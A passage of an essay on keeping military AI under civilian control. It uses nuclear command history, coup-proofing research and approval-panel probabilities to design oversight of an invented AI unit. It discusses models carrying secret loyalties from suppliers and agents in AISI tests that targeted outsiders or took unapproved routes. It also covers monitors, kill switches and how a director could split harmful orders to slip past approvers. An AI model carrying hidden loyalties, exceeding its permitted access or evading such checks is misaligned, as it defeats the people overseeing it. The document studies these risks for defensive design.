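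Both sides may be telling the literal truth, if the switches were simply left at zero when not in use and the equipment stored a different code. This would make little difference to civilian control, because on either account crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, and only other people could stop them. Blair was a committed critic of the air force, but the command's history, written decades before the argument, supports him on this point.

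According to Blair, the change came about because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Those crews would have to work more often, so the command decided to let one of the two members sleep on duty. Crew members had been sleeping on duty all along, he says, in breach of the two-person rule, and the air force had ignored it. Once the command officially allowed naps, it needed a code from outside to compensate for having only one person awake. If he is right, some missiles had for years depended on a lock that the crew could open and a second person who was asleep. A ministry that writes an approval rule for its AI unit should test whether staff follow it during night shifts.

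### Always, never and delegated authority

The air force's wish for quick unlocking was reasonable. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it properly orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to work otherwise. These goals, known as the always/never dilemma, are hard to meet together because every lock or extra approver that guards against misuse can also prevent a lawful order from being carried out. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call the American problem a trilemma because the government also wanted much stricter civilian control than it had over ordinary weapons.

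*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) distinguishes two forms of civilian control over nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians hold either the weapons or the codes until they decide to use the weapons, so the military cannot use them on its own. Under delegative control, commanders have the weapons and the means to fire them, and civilians trust them to wait for an order. Truman's policy in 1948 was assertive. Control over the Minuteman crews of the early 1970s was much closer to delegative, because the crews already had what they needed to unlock their missiles.

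Eisenhower also delegated some of the authority itself. An authorisation dated 22 May 1957 let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances when there was no time for the president to decide. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Feaver and Geers call it pre-delegation and consider it legally sound, because the president has given the order in advance and can take charge again once communications return.

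Its weakness is that the commander must be able to act when nobody in Washington can be reached. The commander therefore can't depend on a code that only Washington holds, and needs everything that goes into a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down. Two crew members who check each other would then both see an order that looks valid and obey it.

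Pre-delegation is also relevant to LeMay's reported remark in September 1957 that striking first was "my policy". Eisenhower had signed the authorisation four months earlier, and Feaver and Geers write that LeMay came to believe he had authority to act in an emergency. Permission to fire when the president is dead or unreachable does not include permission to strike first, but a general who already has the means and some of the authority may find it easier to persuade himself that he has the authority to strike first too.

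Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that assertive and delegative control are two ends of a spectrum, and that states move along it during a crisis. He says every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whether or not it also hands over the authority. A government could therefore start with strict approval rules for its AI unit and loosen them in a war, but it should decide in peacetime how much it would loosen them.

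None of these arrangements requires the president to share the decision to use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that the president alone can order their use in the United States. The codes and the second key confirm the order, but no other elected official has to agree to it. This is why people still discuss Defence Secretary James Schlesinger's reported instruction in 1974 that commanders check unusual launch orders with him.

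### How many approvers, and how independent

Suppose the defence ministry appoints five people to approve the invented unit's most serious orders. Each would go along with an unauthorised order with a probability of 0.1, and each is available to approve a lawful one with a probability of 0.9. If three of the five must agree, the chance that an unauthorised order passes is the chance that exactly three, four or five of them go along:

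10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%

Swapping the two probabilities in the same sum gives the chance that a lawful order is approved. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that all five comply as a bloc.

| Approvals needed | Unauthorised order passes | Lawful order passes | Unauthorised order passes, with a 5% chance of a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver only | 10% | 90% | Not applicable |
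| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 91.9% | 5.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% | 5.0% |

Requiring approval from any three of five people blocks more unauthorised orders than relying on a single approver, and it also lets more lawful orders through. Requiring all five makes an unauthorised order almost impossible, but it would also block about four lawful orders in ten. Staff would soon work around the rule, for example by keeping copies of absent approvers' passwords.

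These results assume that the five people decide separately. They might not if the director had picked them all, or if all five had read the same false briefing. If there is a 5% chance that they act as a bloc, and the bloc always complies, the three-of-five risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. If the bloc instead behaved like one ordinary approver, who complies a tenth of the time, the risk would be only about 1.3%. Friendship among the approvers therefore matters less than a shared reason to approve the order.

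Adding people reduces this risk much less than making the approvers more independent. If the ministry appointed seven approvers and required four to agree, the risk would fall to 0.3% if they were independent, but it would still be 5.3% with the same 5% chance of a bloc. Keeping five approvers and halving the chance of a bloc would lower the risk to 3.3%.

Requiring approval from five members of the unit would provide little more protection than requiring it from one, because all their careers depend on the director. A better panel might have one of the director's deputies, an air force officer from outside the unit, an official from the minister's office, a lawyer employed by the justice ministry and a person chosen by the legislative committee. Each would lose something different by approving a bad order. They could still all decide the same way if they relied on the same summary written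 by the unit's agents, so they need to see the order itself and be able to question the engineer who will carry it out.

The ministry also has to decide how many approvers it should take to stop an operation. If any one of the five could stop it, and each had a 10% chance of stopping a sound operation by mistake, the panel would wrongly stop 41% of sound operations. If two had to agree, the figure would fall to about 8%, and at least two of the five would be available more than 99.9% of the time. Requiring two approvers to stop an operation and three to start one seems a reasonable starting point.

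### Custody, renewal and cut-off for AI systems

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They suggest that armies could keep the usual chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through those officers. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders approved by several senior people. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives would need approval from more people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

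The chain of command suits the invented unit's drones. If an officer at each of the three air bases commanded the drones there, the director would have to win over three people who could refuse or stall, as the Korean colonels did. Joint approval better suits the agents that break into networks, because they can't be divided among bases. A court would probably be too slow to rule on individual operations, but it could rule on a standing change, such as permission to work on networks inside the country.

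Somebody must also hold the model's weights. The ministry could keep them encrypted and split the key into five shares, any three of which would be enough to reconstruct it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The people holding the shares would have the same role as the Atomic Energy Commission had when it held the bombs' cores.

Custodians can block the use of a weapon by controlling one small component. In 1969 state National Guard units manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, but Guard members could not have custody of nuclear warheads because they were not employees of the defence department. According to the Department of Defense, a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead. Custodians also need enough independence to use their control. The 11 civilians at Baker had legal custody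 of the bombs but relied on the military for almost everything else. Custodians of an AI model's weights would need their own engineers, who could tell whether the unit was using the key for the approved model.

The key protects a model only until someone starts it. After that, the computers hold the unlocked weights, and a director could keep using the model by leaving them running. The ministry could therefore make the unit's authority expire at noon each Monday unless three of the five approvers had renewed it. If it expired, the agents would stop taking orders.

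The nuclear record shows why permission should expire automatically. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense agreed that weapons handed over in a defence emergency would return to civilian custody promptly when it ended, "as determined by appropriate commanders" or higher authority. Wellerstein notes that military commanders could also declare the emergency. The officers who received the weapons could therefore decide when to take them and when to return them. Feaver and Geers expect that civilians would struggle to recover delegated authority in a fast-moving crisis. If permission has an expiry date, the director must ask for consent to continue, and the permission ends even if the minister has been deceived or arrested and cannot revoke it.

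Letting permissions expire makes the "always" side of the dilemma worse, because an enemy could disarm the unit by killing three approvers. Naming deputies would reduce this risk, and so would letting some permissions last longer than others. Permission to defend the ministry's own networks might last 30 days, while permission to attack a foreign network might last 24 hours. Feaver and Geers similarly find a stronger case for delegating authority in advance over defensive nuclear weapons, such as air defence missiles, because they are useful only for minutes and their misuse may do less harm. Defence and attack are harder to separate for AI, because finding a weakness in a network is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. The clock that ends each permission must run on equipment that the unit's engineers cannot alter.

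AI is easier to control than a nuclear weapon in one respect, because an AI agent needs electricity and computers for every step it takes, while a missile needs no outside support after launch. An official outside the unit could have the power to disconnect its data centre, which would let civilians withdraw consent during an operation. This would not stop drones that carry their own computers. For those, Davidson and colleagues recommend a remote off-switch under human control that is hard-coded and does not depend on what the AI has learned. An enemy who gained access to that switch could disable the drones, so it needs the same protection as the power to attack.

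### Where the nuclear analogy fails

An inspector can discover that a bomb has been stolen by counting those that remain, but a thief can steal a model by copying it and leaving the original in place. The fingerprint check would not reveal the theft, because the original file would be unchanged. Thieves would also have as much time as they liked to train away the model's refusals, and no self-destruct device of the kind Wiesner wanted could destroy the copy.

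Even if someone copies the model's weights, they can't use them without computers, and running several thousand agents takes a great many. Racks of specialised chips are much harder to hide than a file, so the custodians should track the computers as carefully as the weights. They should guard most closely any version of the model that lacks the usual refusals. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission to use such a version, or never training one at all. These measures will be less effective if later models can do the same work on fewer machines.

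Nuclear orders also rarely need approval. No American president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, and anyone asked to approve one would give it their full attention. By contrast, Feaver and Geers observe that the United States is under some form of cyber attack almost all the time. A unit that defends and attacks networks would send orders to its approvers every day, which would give a dishonest director many chances. An unauthorised order has a 0.9% chance of getting past three of five independent approvers, but if the director tried 100 such orders and the approvers judged each one independently of the others, the chance that at least one passed would be about 58%.

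This objection has a good reply if refusals have consequences. Suppose every refused order is automatically reported to an inspector who works for the legislative committee. The director's first attempt would fail more than 99% of the time, and the inspector would then know about it. A rule that lets the director quietly withdraw a refused order and try again the next week removes most of this protection.

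A patient director might instead divide a harmful order into parts that look harmless. To get the minister a way into the election commission's computers, the director could first ask for a survey of the software that public bodies use, which sounds like defence. A month later, the agents would test one supplier's update system for weaknesses. The unit would then ask to keep its access so that it could watch for foreign hackers. Three approvers could agree to each step in good faith, especially if they were different people each time. Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse becomes clear only over many sessions, and that attack and defence can look alike until late.

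They recommend keeping logs and reviewing patterns of activity together with each user's role and duties. For the invented unit, the same people should see every request in the series, and each request should state what access the unit already has. The panel could also review the unit's total access every month and ask whether it would have approved all of it in January. Reviewers will still miss some plans, because a clever sequence of requests may look like ordinary work until the last step. Access to the election commission should therefore need its own approval, however the unit got it.

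The hardest problem is speed. Suppose 4,000 agents each ask for permission five times a day. If each request needs three approvals, the five-member panel must give 60,000 approvals a day, or 12,000 per member. In an eight-hour day without breaks, each member would have 2.4 seconds per request. Members would end up approving requests without reviewing them, though the records would list every request as approved by humans.

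Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, describe the same difficulty in military planning. A person who approves only the final strike has fewer options, because the AI has already positioned forces and ranked targets. Requiring approval at every step removes the speed that made the system attractive. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit each automated decision.

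In practice the panel would approve classes of orders. For example, it might allow 200 agents to search three named networks for a week without copying personal data or changing any files. This is a form of pre-delegation and carries the same danger, since someone inside the unit holds authority before anyone knows how they will use it. Computer permissions also have to enforce the limits, because agents in AISI's tests targeted outsiders when a task seemed to require it, and a written instruction might not restrain them. If the unit's engineers can widen the limits alone, the panel controls very little, so any change to a class needs the same three approvals as a new one.

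The panel can then check what happens within each class by reading a sample. Suppose that 50 of the day's 20,000 actions break the rules and the members read 200 chosen at random. If they recognise violations when they see them, they have about a 39% chance of catching at least one that day, and about 92% over five such days. Sampling works for misconduct that continues, such as the agents a director leaves in a power grid after an order to withdraw. Orders that could do great harm immediately, such as a drone strike on the capital, have to be rare enough for three people to read each one in full before it takes effect.

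## Rival forces and several AI suppliers

An approval panel that refuses an order cannot stop a command team from carrying it out anyway. Rulers who feared their own armies have often kept a second armed body under a different commander to stop them, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who has studied it across more than a hundred countries, told Hamilton College in 2020 that the second body might be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. To work, it must report to the government separately from the military chain of command and be able to reach the places that plotters would want to seize.

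### Why a rival force resists

Officers in a rival force rarely meet officers in the army, so plotters cannot easily find out whether they would join a coup without attracting attention. Officers in the rival force also have a reason to resist a coup, because new rulers would see their force as something the old government could use to return to power, and would probably disband it. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, she found that this reason to resist mattered much more than the lack of contact between officers in the 16 coup attempts she examined.

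Suppose an officer in a presidential guard has the same preferences as the colonel who would desert the government once the plotters' chances passed 54%, with one exception. The officer values a victory for the plotters at −5 instead of 1, even after joining them, because they will abolish the guard. This officer would desert only if the plotters' chances exceeded 13/18, or about 72%. Colonels in the regular army can guess this, so they will expect the guard to resist and will lower their own estimates of the plotters' chances.

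Kenya is one of De Bruin's cases. In August 1982 junior members of the air force seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Loyal army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, put down the revolt. Because the army did so much of the fighting, it is hard to tell how much the police unit mattered.

Guards can also keep plotters away from the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups from 1950 to 2017 succeeded more often when plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely where a presidential guard existed.

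### Fewer successful coups, but more attempts

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against governments that counterbalance. She compiled the book's data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 from more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and news stories (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Of the 16 attempts she examined closely, 12 failed, but she chose them to show how coups unfold, so they can't be used to estimate how often coup attempts fail in general.

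However, counterweights do not seem to deter coup attempts, and the risk of an attempt is higher in the year after a government creates a new counterweight. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard in the 1960s. Army officers overthrew him in February 1966, and some of them later complained that the guard had received better pay and equipment than the army.

This result is surprising if plotters wait for good odds, as Capozza supposes, because a stronger defence should then mean fewer attempts. De Bruin argues that a new force makes soldiers resentful, and resentful people may act on poor odds. Officers may also want to act before the new force is ready. But she acknowledges that leaders may create counterweights because they already expect a coup, and her data cannot rule this out.

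The kind of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge, new militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. Ghana's guard is therefore a poor basis for generalising about presidential guards. A secret team with powerful AI most resembles an intelligence service, which is a reason to be cautious about creating a second team to rival it.

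Other researchers have found different results. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the field, describes a study by Powell in which countries with more paramilitaries relative to soldiers had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate military organisations made no difference. Böhmelt and Pilster found no relationship between counterbalancing and whether coups succeeded, but they found that attempts were rarest at a middling level of counterbalancing. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. A large frontier police force far from the capital adds to a count of paramilitaries but would do little to stop a coup, and De Bruin collected details of command and deployment to distinguish such forces from those better placed to stop one. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to trust any single figure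 for how much a counterweight helps.

Whether a new force helps a government overall depends on how much it raises the chance of an overthrow attempt and how much it lowers the success rate. Suppose a government faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so its yearly risk of overthrow is 2%. If a new force raises the chance of an attempt to 6% and lowers the success rate to 25%, the risk falls to 1.5%. If the success rate falls only to 40%, the risk rises to 2.4%. Even in the better case, the yearly chance of a failed attempt rises from 2% to 4.5%, and failed attempts may also kill people.

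De Bruin limits her claims to ordinary military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. She also studies how rulers survive, including Manuel Noriega of Panama and Fidel Castro, and a force that protects a ruler does not necessarily protect civilian authority. In January 2025, South Korea's presidential security service blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest Yoon after his declaration of martial law. A counterweight that answers only to the head of government could help carry out an executive coup, so at least one body with the means to resist has to answer to somebody else.

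### The cost in war

Rulers who protect themselves against coups often end up with less effective armies. Sudduth describes how Saddam Hussein promoted Iraqi officers mainly for loyalty, sometimes punished competent ones, and restricted training and communication among his commanders. His forces then struggled with complex operations against Iran and in the Gulf War. Muammar Gaddafi used similar methods in Libya, and his army did badly in Chad. North Vietnam's leaders, who feared a coup less, relaxed their political control of the army.

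Pilster and Böhmelt tested the pattern on battles between 1965 and 1999. The more coup-proofing an attacker had done relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier it killed.

A democracy that buys AI from several companies would not need to copy Saddam's purges, so it should weaken its forces less than he did. Keeping units apart would still do some harm, because forces that never train together coordinate poorly and money for a second force comes out of the first one's budget. The equivalent problems for AI are that agents cannot read each other's reports, two teams find the same weakness because neither may tell the other, and a limited supply of chips is split between them.

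According to research by Brown and colleagues that Sudduth also mentions, rulers who have weakened their own armies look for substitutes that do not require trusting the army, such as alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Military AI under a small, trusted team could become another such substitute. A leader who adopted it for this reason would have made the army less able to stage a coup, but the team controlling the AI could attempt one instead.

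### Several suppliers and one hidden model

Davidson and colleagues call the AI version of this idea "balance of production". They want several companies to supply autonomous military systems, so that no single company could enable a coup by corrupting its products. Whether splitting the contracts achieves this depends on how much of the force a plotter needs.

Suppose three companies each supply a third of a country's military drones, and each AI model independently has a 2% chance of carrying a secret loyalty. The table compares the chance that enough drones are compromised when all three companies use the same model and when each uses a different one.

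| Share of the drones a plotter needs | One shared model | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2% | 5.9% |
| Two thirds | 2% | 0.12% |
| All of them | 2% | 0.0008% |

If a plotter needs most of the drones, using separate models greatly reduces the risk. The true risk would be even lower than the second row shows, because the two corrupted models would have to serve the same person. But if a third of the drones is enough, buying from three companies nearly triples the risk, since any of them could supply a corrupted model. Plotters have often won with a small part of an army because the rest stood aside, so a third being enough (the first row) is a serious possibility.

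The remaining drones therefore have to resist. In De Bruin's account, guards resist mainly because they fear for their jobs, but an AI agent has no job to lose. It will defend the parliament only if somebody has trained or ordered it to. The government has to decide in advance who may give that order. If only the head of government can, two thirds of the drones will do nothing in an executive coup.

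The "one shared model" column also applies when different suppliers use the same model, which is easy to miss in a list of contracts. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate arms companies may all build on AI from a single developer, which could then corrupt everything they sell. If a ministry had bought Maven while it ran on Claude, along with a competing product that also used Claude, it would have had two suppliers but only one model. An ordinary security flaw in the shared model would affect every product built on it, as a secret loyalty would.

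Even products with different names may not be independent. A company may further train another developer's model, or train its own on data that another model wrote. Either way, the resulting model could inherit a loyalty. A ministry should require each supplier to name the underlying model and every other model used to make it, and to report any change. During an exercise, the ministry could check the answers by switching off every copy of one model for a day and seeing which products stopped working. This would reveal shared models but not shared training data.

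### The argument over one national project

Independent models can come only from independent developers, and some people want the United States to have fewer of them. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental tasks. Davidson and colleagues list this recommendation among calls for a centralised project, but the commission proposed funding several AI, cloud and data-centre companies and did not say that they should merge.

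Supporters of a single project make a reasonable case. It would have fewer sets of model weights to protect, could use the government's best security, and would have no domestic competitors to race against. Pooling the country's chips might extend its lead over China, which would leave time to slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. Legislators would also have only one director to question.

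Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines most of these claims and finds them weaker than they look. Two of its researchers, Davidson and Hadshar, also worked on the coup report, so the two publications should not count as independent judgements.

A single AI project would be harder to steal from than several smaller companies, but it would also attract more determined thieves, probably sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than those companies combined. The government could also help the smaller companies with security or require them to meet its security standards.

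Competition can make companies careless, as supporters of a single project say, but regulation could limit this. Companies also have reasons to examine a competitor's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Even within a single project, teams might race one another.

The effect of a single American project on the US lead over China is harder to predict. China might respond by centralising its own development, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the project as the way to beat China, it might struggle to pause it even with a comfortable lead.

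Accountability seems the weakest argument for a single project. A committee can question one director more easily than ten chief executives, but it also needs someone who can tell whether the answers are true. Forethought points out that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and it would work so closely with the government that neither would be much of a check on the other. Davidson and colleagues add that several developers of similar ability could supply systems that monitor each other in dangerous settings, which is impossible if one project is far ahead.

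Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very unclear. That uncertainty seems right, since someone who thinks theft by China is far more likely than a coup could accept all of these points and still prefer one project.

The same organisation has also given reasons for a government-led project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project to build AGI could come to govern the world, it is more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run that project under a time-limited arrangement. The argument is explicitly conditional on that possibility, and it favours several governments over one.

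If a government centralises anyway, Davidson and colleagues would require the legislature to approve the appointment and dismissal of the project's leaders, give courts and legislative committees oversight, and involve allies if possible. They cite the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada had a joint committee on nuclear weapons, as an example to follow. They would also license several companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them. This would let more people use the technology, but every product would contain the same underlying model, so licensing would not protect against a loyalty planted in that model. Forethought also notes that such safeguards would depend on policy, whereas companies have to compete to survive, so a government could abandon the safeguards more easily than companies could stop competing. It asks what would make a project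 obey the safeguards once it had become very powerful.

The American military has moved towards buying AI from more suppliers, and in May 2026 it made eight agreements for classified work. These may involve fewer than eight independent models, because some technology companies resell models built by others.

### A second team beside the thirty

Suppose the invented democracy creates a second unit of 12 people inside an independent inspectorate, whose head the legislature appoints. The unit runs a model from a different developer on its own computers. It receives a copy of all traffic leaving the defence ministry's network and can close the connection. It has no drones and no authority to break into anything.

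This second unit could have exposed the director who left forty agents in a foreign power grid. The agents are useful only if they exchange messages with the ministry. Encryption would hide the contents, but the unit could notice that the messages continued after the minister had ended the operation. It would have to know about the order, so the minister's office should send it copies of such orders directly instead of relying on the director. If the director had set the agents up to report through computers elsewhere, the unit might not see the messages.

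It could also help defend against the plan to break into the election commission. Its agents could search the commission's software for weaknesses and help repair them before anyone used them. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone doing this work might keep a weakness secret and exploit it, so they suggest that several people oversee the work. They would also exclude anyone well placed to insert secret loyalties from the early defensive work, which here would rule out the first unit's six engineers.

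The second model needs to be good enough to interpret what the first one is doing. If the first unit gets each new model a year before the inspectorate does, or has fifty times as many chips, the inspectorate's independence will be of little use.

If the second unit could stop the first unit's operations, it would sometimes stop lawful ones. Suppose the first unit carries out 2,000 operations a year, of which five are unauthorised. The second unit catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, so about 20 of its 24 alarms a year are false. If it closed the connection after every alarm, it would interrupt 20 lawful operations, some of which might be protecting a hospital. A better rule would let it hold an operation for two hours while the approval panel looks at the evidence, unless the operation is defending the country's own networks against an attack in progress.

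The teams could also come into conflict without any bad intent. The Washington Post reported that in 2008 American military specialists shut down a website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia were using to watch extremists, despite the CIA's objections. The operation also disrupted servers in other countries. AI agents could do something similar within seconds. If the first unit's agents tested a public network for weaknesses, the second unit's agents might mistake them for foreign hackers and block them. If the blocked agents then tried an unapproved route, as some did in AISI's tests, they would look even more like hackers.

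The approval panel, not the first unit, should keep the list of that unit's authorised activity, because a dishonest director could label anything as authorised. The second unit should check unknown activity against this list. Neither unit's agents should take any action against the other unit beyond closing a connection unless a human decides on it.

Having two units also means there are two models that a foreign state could steal or corrupt, and two groups of people who might leak secrets. Keeping the second unit out of offensive work limits the damage, because its model does not need to be trained to carry out attacks and its staff do not need to know the names of human spies.

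De Bruin's findings suggest that announcing a rival unit could itself be dangerous. A director who learns that the rival will be ready in six months has that long to act before the rival's agents can stop anything, and may also have a grievance. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), a study of how dictators manage to divide their forces without provoking the army, starts from the idea that timing determines whether coup-proofing works. A democracy has an easier option than a dictator who inherits a powerful army, because it can set up both units together, before either has much to lose, and give neither the first claim on new models.

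The rivalry could also disappear. If staff move between the units, or all hope to work for the same contractor later, the second unit will have less reason to report the first. The evidence from coups suggests that people resist when they would lose out if the plotters won, so the second unit's members need separate careers and a separate budget.

The inspectorate's powers would not stop several hundred armed drones. The government could arm another force with drones to stop them, but a dispute over who is in lawful command could then become a battle. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. Her example is the Dominican Republic, where a bloodless coup in 1963 was followed by an attempt in 1965 that led to a civil war.

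A safer arrangement would give the other force control over what the drones need and the means to defend the capital. Air force officers outside the director's command could store the drones' weapons and release them only for approved missions. Police could guard the data centre and control the switch that cuts its power. A third command could run the air defences around the parliament and the ministries. Each of these bodies could obstruct the director without being able to take over the government, though the air defences could still shoot at the wrong aircraft in the confusion.

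## Whether military AI should refuse unlawful orders

Police who guard a data centre and officers who store a drone's weapons can obstruct a command team from outside. The team's own AI agents could also obstruct it if they refused unlawful orders, as soldiers are required to do.

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, including ones they think foolish, and must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which are orders that anyone of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal. The law presumes that any other order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it takes the risk of being wrong.

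In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. The police said they had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. An Israeli court convicted eight of them in 1958 and described the standard for refusing orders, writing that the illegality of such an order flies above it like a black flag. Units in nearby villages had the same order, but some of their officers let people go home. The order led to a massacre in one village and not in others partly because different people were deciding. Copies of a single AI model would probably have made the same decision in every village, whether that was to shoot or to let people go home.

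### My Lai and the Thompson drone

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children, in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) describes how Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson saw the killing from his helicopter and landed several times to help the villagers. Lieutenant William Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get some villagers out of a bunker, and told his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on the villagers or on him. Calley later said he had followed his captain's orders, which the captain denied giving. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people.

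Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that would fly above an assault, recognise that the people below were unarmed, and tell the soldiers so by text or voice. They consider this impossible today but increasingly plausible, since infantry already train with drones and companies advertise software to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Probasco and Jang distinguish three roles for a military AI system. A tool only carries out a narrow task, such as filming the village. A coach can weigh one goal against another and advise the soldiers to stop, but they are free to ignore it. An enforcer can make them stop, for example by threatening to shoot. A drone that reports the lieutenant to a higher headquarters falls between coach and enforcer, because he can still ignore it but would face consequences. Probasco and Jang do not recommend any of these roles, but they want commanders to choose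 one deliberately, because each changes how much the soldiers decide for themselves.

A drone that reports to headquarters should also report to somebody outside the unit's chain of command, because officers at headquarters may cover up what they learn. Hugh Thompson's complaints helped to stop the killing at My Lai that day, but the army then hid the massacre for more than a year, until a former soldier, Ron Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress and other officials.

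An AI that could use force against lawbreakers would be far more dangerous than one that only refuses orders. If a drone is allowed to fire on its own side whenever it judges that they are breaking the law, anyone who can mislead it about the facts or the law can make it fire on the guards outside a parliament. Thompson went well beyond refusing an order, since nobody had ordered him to kill anyone. A machine that only refuses needs much less power than he used, because it only has to do nothing.

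### Obedience, law or values

The simplest design is an AI system that obeys its commander and leaves questions of law to people. American policy comes closest to this. Defence Department Directive 3000.09, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the same article, a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency favours specialised software that does only what its user asks and has passed tests for that job. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

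Obedience makes an AI system predictable and keeps responsibility with people whom a court can punish. But an obedient system would also carry out a corrupt order. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) warns that such an order would pass through every level of an automated army without resistance. Torges counts refusal on narrow grounds, such as legality, among the safeguards that could restore some of that resistance.

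In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a second design, in which an agent is loyal to the people it works for only within the bounds of the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. Current models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues do not want engineers to translate a few statutes into computer code, the approach earlier writers imagined. A capable agent could look up the relevant statutes and court decisions, notice when they change, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

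The proposal would also require changing the law, which now places duties on people, and on companies and governments through the people who act for them. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those that people have. For high-stakes work such as government, the law would also require developers to design agents that obey those duties. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a complement to holding people liable for what their agents do. Liability alone is weak protection in government, because immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits after the harm is done. In their introduction to the later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call such agents a "plausibly desirable" technology.

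The third design gives a system broader values, such as honesty, care for people and respect for legitimate government, and relies on it to apply them. Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* goes further and suggests that it would be useful to instil a resistance to violence in these systems. A pacifist model would be a poor choice for a defence ministry that answers to an elected government, because it would refuse to take part in lawful wars as well as massacres.

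The three designs would often behave alike. They differ most when a law is valid but terrible, as the last row of the table shows.

| Order to the invented unit's agents | Obeys its commander | Puts the law first | Has broader values |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a useful operation for a foolish reason | Obeys | Obeys | Probably obeys, but objects |
| Break into the election commission | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
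| Enforce a valid new law that bans the main opposition party | Obeys | Probably obeys | May refuse |

The last case is realistic. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers stood in the building. A system that put the law first might have treated the cabinet's decrees as binding, while one with broader values might have refused them. But to build the second system, designers would have to give a weapon a great deal of power by letting it judge the law itself.

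### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Two leading developers have published the standards they use in training. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, follows the broader-values design. Anthropic wants its Claude models to help avoid catastrophes, including one in which a group of people use AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power" (quoted in *How much control should the US government have over AI*).

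Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic worries that advanced AI could let people seize power without human followers. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such plans have traditionally required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or military power, but this rule covers only the most flagrant cases. In lesser cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic says that existing law may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change to allow them, so Claude's support for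 checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal offers no equivalent protection against a bad but valid law.

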